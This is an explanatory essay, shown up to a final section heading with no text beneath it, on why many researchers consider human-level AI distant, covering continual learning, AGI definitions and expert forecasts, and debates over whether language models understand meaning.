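# Why human-level AI is considered far off: communication, nuance and continual learning

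## The argument and the systems it is about

Many researchers think human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work, is still far off. They often argue that current systems do not fully understand meaning and nuance, and so do not communicate as people do, and that these systems do not keep learning once they are in use. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from an online forum, researchers who list what is missing often put the failure to keep learning first.

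For example, a new employee might leave refunds out of the monthly sales figures. After her manager corrects her once, she subtracts them the next month without a reminder. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, will also apply the correction for the rest of the conversation. But in a new session a month later, it is liable to leave refunds out again unless the manager repeats the correction or software has saved it and includes it in the model's input.

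### How developers make and release a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and the weights store what the network has learned. They start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous body of text. At each point the network predicts what comes next, and an algorithm shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of general-purpose AI for policymakers, reports that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model. It can continue almost any text plausibly, but nobody has yet trained it to do what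 a user asks.

In post-training, developers first give the model examples of the behaviour they want and adjust its weights to fit them, which is called fine-tuning. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a reward or penalty for each one changes the weights again. The reward can be based on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, and less from size alone. It is hard to write an automatic check for whether a reply picked up on a user's hint, so progress there might be slower.

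After release, the model's weights normally stay fixed during deployment, the period in which people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's introduction to the problem, points out that telling the model it did a good job does not change its weights. The company may collect such comments and train a later version on them, but this is a separate process. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* says, "When users are talking to the model, it isn't learning." The researchers Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik criticized this in a March 2026 paper, as The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports. They object that all the learning takes place before release and that human engineers run it.

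Fixed weights have advantages. If every conversation changed the model, hostile users could teach it racism, and well-meaning ones could gradually erode its original training. Safety testers also need a stable version to examine, so that their results stay valid until the developer releases the next one. Developers fine-tune their models again after launch, so the weights are fixed only between releases. They also connect the models to databases of recent facts.

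### The context window and the harness

A model with fixed weights can still get better at a task as it goes along, because its output also depends on the text in its context window. The window is the text a model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far, any documents the user supplied, and the results of any programs the model has run. Context windows have grown very large. The News International's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks* gives the window of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, as one million tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to fill about a dozen novels. Material in the window can make the model better at a task without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. OpenAI's GPT-3 first demonstrated it in 2020.

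*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning from experience. In one of its tasks, a model has to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon product reviews. The labels are deliberately obscure (a column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified), and prices are stored in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The model may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it leaves unused. If every question starts with an empty context window, the model has to keep rediscovering that electronics prices are in cents, but if the earlier questions and results are still in the window, it can go almost straight to the answer. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and change formats, and the model has to notice that some of what it learned earlier is now wrong.

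The context window empties at the end of a session, so anything that needs to last must be stored elsewhere. This is handled by the harness, the software around a model that runs its actions and keeps its notes, memories and tools. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls much the same thing "scaffolding".) When a chatbot appears to remember a user from last week, its harness has stored some text in a database and copied the relevant part back into the context window. Transformer compares this to the way Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, tattoos clues on his body because he cannot form new memories.

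*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a set of workplace tasks for testing AI agents, puts the whole arrangement into one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

θ stands for the weights, s for everything the harness retains, and e for the latest experience, such as a failed attempt and the feedback on it. U is the procedure that uses experience to update the system. An agent could in principle learn by changing θ, s, or both. In nearly all products of 2026, θ stays fixed and only s changes. The correction about refunds would be a line of text in s. For it to help next month, the harness must save it and retrieve it at the right moment, and the model must then apply it to a report that may look rather different. The employee has to do something similar, but she doesn't need anyone to build a system for storing and retrieving the correction.

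### The four steps

These models are much more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. It also reports that two independent groups confirmed the computer-checked proof a day later. Claude Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in black hole physics, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'* describes how more than 1,000 agents running on the same model wrote a working operating system in eight days.

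The case for thinking that human-level AI is nevertheless distant runs as follows:

1. Human-level AI must understand meaning and nuance, communicate as people do, and keep learning.
2. Today's systems lack these abilities.
3. No known method, scaled up, will supply them soon.
4. So human-level AI is far off.

People seldom state all four steps together. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, comes close to stating the first two in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes* (February 2026). He argues that models have no good way to revise what they know after a failure, and he would not call them AGI (artificial general intelligence, the industry's usual term for something close to human-level AI) until they can get themselves unstuck. But he left OpenAI to work on this problem, so he presumably does not think it is hopeless.

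Whether human-level AI needs these abilities depends partly on how the term is defined, which no test score will settle. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, defines AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that the newest models are "almost" there by that standard. But his definition expressly leaves out dealing with other people, which is much of what "communicate as people do" would demand. Evidence can help establish what real jobs require and whether a substitute for these abilities would be good enough. For example, new employees are often said to need six months before they are worth their pay. Dwarkesh Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the optimists' reply that a large enough context window could hold those six months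 of experience.

Experiments can test whether today's systems lack these abilities, though each result holds only for the models tested and dates quickly. Much also depends on what counts as learning. Transformer uses the word only for changes to the weights, so by its definition a deployed model with fixed weights can't learn. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish three levels in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*: what accumulates in the context window and vanishes with the session, what an external store carries between sessions, and what changes the system's own parameters. By their definition, widely used systems already learn after release, and the open question is how well. The broader definition seems better for judging this argument, since an employer cares whether the refunds get subtracted, not where the correction is stored.

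A capable model can score highly without having learned anything along the way, so Asawa and colleagues run each system twice on the same questions, the second time with no memory of earlier questions. Suppose a system answers the thirtieth database question using three of its 15 allowed queries. It has saved 12 of the 15, so it scores 0.8. If it needs nine queries without memory, it scores 0.4, and the difference of 0.4 is what experience contributed. If it needs three queries both times, experience contributed nothing.

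The evidence on meaning and nuance comes from comprehension tests and daily use, where reports are mixed. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, can solve extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what its user wants. When the model came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with. Mollick had Fable 5.2 rebuild a notoriously difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but, in his word, joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game with bells to ring. The model made each repair in minutes, but it had not identified any of the faults itself. Mollick is unsure whether to blame the model's taste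 or his own instructions, and the same doubt is reasonable for most anecdotes of this type.

Such a profile is usually called "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others that look easier. A system's ability to prove a theorem is therefore little evidence of whether it would pick up a hint or remember a correction, and vice versa. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while still struggling to plan a wedding.

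The part of the argument most open to challenge is its forecast that no known method will supply the missing abilities soon. The relevant evidence is the record of earlier obstacles, the trend as developers scale up their methods, and any existing prototypes. According to Patel, AI companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will overcome these deficits, much as sheer computing power overcame the old research problems of language processing. Not all critics of language models think the obstacles are deep. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, estimates that such models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he also considers catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new, "totally curable" with an algorithm from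 his own circle.

Modest prototypes of models that change their own weights also exist. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them and raised its accuracy on held-out mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Continual learning requires such gains to accumulate, but every session started again from the original weights. The experiment does show that fixed weights are a choice developers could revisit.

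The conclusion follows from the three premises, provided that "soon" and "far off" refer to the same stretch of time. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would give all three together about a 51% chance. Even if a premise is false, human-level AI could be far off for reasons the argument leaves out. Expert forecasts estimate the date directly, so they are relevant whether or not one accepts the premises.

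## What "human-level" means and when experts expect it

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI was here. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived." A few months earlier, a large panel of experts had given 2050 as its median date. The two sides might not disagree much about what the models can do. As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither executive named a definition or a test, whereas the question put to the panel included a demanding definition. People usually define human-level AI by mental abilities, by jobs or tasks, or by an effect on the economy, and the expected date can shift by decades depending on which they choose.

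### Mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list of abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that has at least the same range of mental abilities as a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each. To make this measurable, the paper adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory. The paper lists ten abilities worth 10% each, divides each into smaller tasks, and scores GPT-4 (released in 2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on them. A total of 100% counts as AGI.

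| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

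Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. The sample tasks are everyday ones, such as recalling a grocery list or formatting a balance sheet to match a standard that came up earlier in the week. One task is almost identical to the case of the employee and the refunds, since the system has to link a correction to the right setting and keep applying it without a reminder. Both models scored zero on everything in this category, and Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck.

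GPT-5 did much better at understanding meaning. It got full marks for reading comprehension, common sense and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. In one sample theory-of-mind question, a shopper picks up a can of crisps with mould inside, and the model has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. These three items make up only 7% of the total and are a limited test of whether a model communicates as people do. Still, by this definition, GPT-5 falls short far more in learning than in understanding meaning.

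Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses their figures. The 57% score is therefore for a model from August 2025, and several rows of the table are probably out of date.

Whether a current product would still score zero for storage depends partly on what the tester allows. A chatbot whose surrounding software saves notes might well recall the grocery list. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses one strength to cover for a missing ability in this way. They object that very long contexts are expensive to run and stop working once a task has built up weeks of material, and that searching a database for facts is no substitute for learning from experience. *Definitional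 alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of ways to define AGI, notes that the list of abilities comes from psychology, but whoever runs the test chooses the weighting and the rules about memory.

A model's score also depends on the choice of test. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4 Turbo, a close relative of GPT-4, scored above the 99.9th percentile of humans for working memory on a standard adult IQ test. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 only 2% out of a possible 10%, because most of their working-memory tasks involve sounds, images or video.

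Adding up the ten scores also assumes that a strength can make up for a total absence elsewhere. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages:

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the share of the marks a model earned on ability $i$. When $p = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as $p$ falls towards −1, the weakest abilities count more heavily. At $p = 0$ it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of all ten scores. Fourati averages the results over every $p$ from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

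Nearly all of GPT-5's drop from 57% to 24% comes from its zero for memory storage. Fourati's basic point seems right, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept a version of it, saying that a system with a total of 90% and nothing for storage would have a form of amnesia. But Fourati's measure also implies that even a mediocre memory would close much of the gap. If GPT-5 had earned 30% of the marks for storage, with everything else unchanged, it would score roughly 55% on that measure.

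A paper co-written by Yann LeCun proposes dropping the term AGI and judging systems by how quickly they learn new skills, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*. By that standard, a system that cannot learn falls short, whatever else it can do.

*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives the only published forecast for the ten-ability score, Adam Khoja's estimate of when a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95%. He puts the chance at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. Even a model that is perfect at everything else needs more than half the marks for memory storage to pass 95%, so he must expect major progress on that problem. The article argues that ordinary engineering will probably fix the other gaps but that memory needs a breakthrough about as big as the one behind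 the first reasoning models in 2024. In a later note, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident. This is only one person's view, and he helped write the definition on which the score is based.

### Tasks and occupations

Most surveys ask when machines will be able to do human work. The best-known series began in 2016 with a survey of 352 machine learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The largest round, in autumn 2023, asked 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The question was about feasibility, not adoption. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047.

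The date barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060). It then moved 13 years earlier within a year, the same year ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

A smaller group in the 2023 survey was asked when machines could carry out every human occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later than the forecast for machines beating people at every task. This is strange because an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. The occupation group had first considered particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, which may have made the obstacles more vivid. Some may have been thinking about physical work, or about when employers would actually adopt the machines.

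A subtler change in wording also made a large difference. Some researchers were asked for the year by which the "every task" milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others were asked how likely it was by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead, and their answers implied a wait of 34 years. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

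The best recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly polls AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also polls superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, it asked about a commercially available AI system that would:

- outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job (going by how people performed in 2025); and
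- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave a year, assuming that this happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

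People often quote the 2050 figure without the assumption attached to it. Multiplying the experts' numbers together gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039, and the chance does not reach 50% until the late 2050s. (Combining medians in this way is rough, but it shows the direction of the error.)

The definition is also among the strictest, because a single field where AI fell short, such as psychotherapy or diplomacy, would delay the date however well AI did elsewhere. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), AI only had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. There is some doubt about what the panelists had in mind, since a footnote to the 2026 results describes the standard as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

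An occupational standard covers abilities that the ten-part score mostly leaves out. Good therapists and managers notice what people leave unsaid and remember it at the next meeting. An AI that outperformed nine-tenths of therapists and managers would need these abilities or a very good substitute.

### Economic effects

OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. "Most" is easier to satisfy than "every", but somebody still has to decide when a system has met the definition. *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that under a contract from October 2025, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts confirmed that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the companies replaced this trigger with fixed dates, 2030 for the revenue share and 2032 for Microsoft's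 licence to OpenAI's models.

The two companies had also reportedly considered a simpler standard, an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone brought in billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that make human labour economically obsolete, which would also have to do physical work. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) uses a test for one profession, trying to predict when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

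If AI could do most paid work, economic growth should eventually rise. Anthropic's report *The AI Expectations Gap* (October 2026) compared the company's staff with the American public and inferred how fast each group expected the economy to be growing in 2030. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* gives the medians as 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public, against actual growth of 2.2% in the previous year. Even the public's figure is more than double that rate, so respondents may not have thought of their answers as implying such fast growth.

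The same report also covers scientific discoveries and people's own jobs. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the 1,334 staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 US adults. Both polls took place in August, and by September the public's figure had risen to 44%. Staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while US workers expected 28%.

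The groups largely agreed about current AI. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each thought it could already design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. They disagreed mainly about how fast AI will improve. Anthropic's staff often try unreleased models, which might give them a better sense of this, but they also work for a company whose value depends on high expectations.

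Company leaders have given earlier dates than almost anyone else. Elon Musk has said AI should be able to do all digital work by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At Anthropic, the median employee expects AI to be able to do 95% of the work of building a new model by the end of 2030.

Automating AI research is a narrower goal than any of the definitions above. Hendrycks and colleagues treat an AI that can do all AI research on its own as a separate milestone, which might come before or after AGI. If it came first, it could speed up work on the missing abilities. Anyone who expects OpenAI to meet its target therefore has a reason to expect human-level AI well before 2050.

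### Where "far off" is the majority view

If "far off" means more than ten years away, most experts on the 2026 panel think that AI able to outdo top professionals in every desk job is far off, since even the 25% mark falls in 2039. The 2023 survey supports the same conclusion for "every task" and supports it much more strongly for "every occupation". Nobody has surveyed experts about the ten-ability score or "most economically valuable work", so there is no majority view on either. The one available forecast for the ten-ability score is 2028. An expert could consistently expect AI to do most economically valuable work by the early 2030s but not meet the panel's standard until 2050, because the last few occupations could take that much longer.

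In another survey, published in a 2025 report by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports the claim that today's methods are not enough. People sometimes cite it as evidence that human-level AI is distant, but the question did not ask when AGI would arrive, so the result is little evidence of how long better methods will take. Khoja, for example, thinks that memory needs a breakthrough and still expects AGI, as he defines it, by about 2028.

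Experts have also tended to underestimate how quickly AI would progress in mathematics and programming. In 2023, AI researchers thought it would take 27 years before AI could solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. One of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that AI benchmark results had outpaced most panelists' near-term forecasts.

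In the spring 2026 round, experts predicted the length of the longest software task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

These misses are a good reason to move the median dates earlier, though it's hard to say how far. Work in mathematics and programming can be checked automatically, so progress there may have been unusually fast. There is no comparable record for forecasts about whether AI will understand a hint or remember a correction from last month, and the panel's last few occupations might depend on those abilities.

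## Whether language models understand meaning

Some researchers doubt that AI understands language at all. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in natural language processing (the field that builds software for handling text and speech) agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Models have improved greatly since then, but the dispute continues, partly because people use "understand" in at least three senses.

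Understanding can mean using words correctly. In this sense, a system understands the word "refund" if it can define the word, spot refunds in a ledger and subtract them from sales. Understanding can also mean tracking, which is having internal states that correspond to what the words are about. When such a system reads that a shop has returned a customer's money, its internal state changes to reflect this, and its later answers depend on the change. A third meaning is conscious comprehension, the experience of grasping what someone means.

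Human-level AI, as researchers usually define it, requires only correct use. The definitions based on mental abilities, jobs and economic effects all concern what a system can do, not whether it is conscious. Tracking is not strictly required either, but a system without it would have to rely on memorised patterns, which would probably fail in unfamiliar situations. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It says that current models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains but lack the body, the continuing learning and the stable internal state that would support human-like, experiential understanding.

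### The classic arguments against

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, used a children's story to argue that computers could not translate as well as people. In the story, a boy named John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A translator needs the same knowledge if the other language has different words for the two kinds of pen. Bar-Hillel thought a program could get such knowledge only from a sort of universal encyclopedia, which he considered a fantasy. Bar-Hillel (1962) later wrote that the quality of fully automatic translation would never approach that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

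He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that somebody would have to write this knowledge down for the machine. Networks trained on enough text learn facts about the sizes of things without anyone listing them. His argument has the same form as the modern one: no known method will supply this, so the goal is very distant. It failed because researchers developed a new method.

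Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, made a more radical argument, which would apply even to a perfect translator. He imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of Chinese. The argument has two premises:

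1. A computer running a program only manipulates symbols according to their shape.
2. A person could do exactly the same and understand nothing.

Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. But he held that a thinking machine would need the same causal powers as a brain, and that no program provides these by itself.

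The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system, including the man, the rules and his notes, might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand no Chinese. But this might only show that he would be unaware of any understanding that resulted, and it's hard to trust anyone's intuition about a person who has memorised billions of rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists several other replies, including the "other minds" reply that behaviour is also our only evidence that other people understand.

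Forecasters of human-level AI don't need to settle whether language models understand meaning, because Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the room answers perfectly. Even if he is right, a machine could do everything a Chinese speaker does at a desk. His argument is about conscious comprehension, or something close to it, and gives no reason to expect poor performance.

Stevan Harnad's "symbol grounding problem", from 1990, is the question of how symbols get their meaning. If someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, each definition leads only to more unfamiliar symbols. Harnad concluded that at least some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols, and he proposed perception.

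Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, consider whether language models face the same problem, given that their internal states are vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than symbols. They think people confuse several kinds of grounding, and that the relevant kind is reference, which an internal state has when it is about a particular thing in the world. They argue that a state can acquire reference through its history. For example, if human raters mark down a model's false answers about rivers, training preserves the internal states that helped the model get rivers right, so those states now have the function of carrying information about rivers. They conclude that cameras and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that they decline to say whether a grounded model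 understands anything, which leaves it unclear what grounding achieves. The objection to their theory is fair, but they only need to show that a lack of direct perception does not rule out reference.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the most influential argument about language models specifically in 2020. Two people, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and eventually cuts one of them off and replies in his place. It manages small talk well. Then the person on the other island reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no useful advice to give. The argument runs:

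1. The meaning of words lies in their connection to something outside language, such as objects or a speaker's intentions.
2. A model's training text contains only words.
3. The patterns among words do not reveal that connection.

Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Unlike Searle, they predict that such a model will fail at some task, so their argument bears on performance.

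Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise. They hold that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which they call its conceptual role. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives the examples of "justice", "prime number" and "quark", which nobody learns by pointing at things. Text contains a lot of information about how such concepts are related. This reply is more convincing for "prime number" than for "red" or "heavy", where perception seems to contribute something that text leaves out.

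The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen question the third premise. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because they belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. A model trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to things in much the same way. The second premise is out of date for many products, because current models often also train on images and sound, receive human ratings, and run programs and observe the results.

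Any current chatbot can offer advice about bears and sticks. This is weaker evidence against Bender and Koller than it seems, because chatbots learn from the web, which contains a lot of advice about bears, while the octopus had only two people's messages. Sceptics can still say that models only reuse what others have written. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version of this view, held by the researchers Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul. They credit models only with "instrumental knowledge", meaning statistical connections that allow useful predictions without a grounded grasp of concepts. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist, thinks researchers should look inside the models to find out whether they understand meaning.

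### World models inside networks

The best-known attempt to do so used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. One move can change many squares, and which moves are legal depends on the current position. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on written lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. The network learned to continue games with legal moves nearly every time.

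Othello-GPT could have done this by learning which moves tend to follow which. To find out whether it was tracking the board, the researchers trained probes, small separate networks that try to work out what is on each square from the numbers inside Othello-GPT. The probes succeeded, so the information was present. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal numbers to match a slightly different position. Othello-GPT's predictions then changed to fit the altered board, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The network was using its record of the board to choose moves, which is tracking in a fairly strong sense.

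Later work found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that when discs are labelled this way, even the simplest kind of probe can recover the whole board with over 99% accuracy. The paper also reports that Llama-2, a language model Meta released in 2023, has internal representations of geographical location and calendar time. Learning such representations can take a lot of training. A person can learn the rules of Othello in a few minutes, but one of the two Othello training sets that *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes contains almost 24 million artificial games.

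The main counter-evidence comes from Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks gave valid directions almost every time, but when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' answers, it contained streets that could not exist. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced detours. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) cites this work as evidence that a model can do well on tests for a world model and still fail at subtly different tasks.

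The two results are compatible. Learning to predict sequences can produce an internal model of the world behind them, but that model may be incomplete, and the gaps may not show until conditions change, such as when a road is closed. Both experiments used small networks trained on a single subject, so they are only indirect evidence about the systems people use. Researchers mostly study those systems by testing their behaviour.

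### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test based on sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" must be the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" must be the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader can't use it to find the answer. The reader has to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small, a fact much like the one behind Bar-Hillel's playpen example.

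Levesque named these pairs after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained an early example. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a history co-written by two people who helped to develop the test, explains why the pairs seemed so hard to cheat. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will get one sentence right and its twin wrong, so it scores 50%, while people score around 95%. Levesque also excluded pairs that simple word associations could solve, such as one about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

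In a 2016 competition, six systems attempted 60 similar pronoun problems and the best got 58%. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) reports that in 2018 a system reached 57.1% on the original collection, the first to beat chance there. The record rose to 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. The record-setting systems were language models with ordinary pretraining, fine-tuned on large numbers of similar sentences. A model can answer a schema without anyone programming in facts about suitcases, by replacing "it" with each candidate in turn and choosing the version it rates as more probable.

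In a 2011 email, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the Winograd schema challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques that did nothing to solve the problem of understanding. After models passed the test, Yanai Elazar and colleagues offered three explanations for the apparent progress: lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences, and answers or reasoning that models had picked up from their huge training sets. When they corrected for these, the models' scores dropped significantly. Kocijan and colleagues accept that solving Winograd schemas is not a good stand-in for common sense.

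However, simple word associations can't explain most of the success. Another group found that such associations could solve 37 of the 273 standard sentences. Even if the 90.1% system got all 37 right, it must also have got about 89% of the others right. Leakage is harder to rule out, because many of the sentences had been online for years. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) likewise found that language models do well on standard pronoun tests but often fail after slight changes that would not trouble a person. Its experiments used models up to the Llama 3.1 generation of 2024.

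### The car wash question

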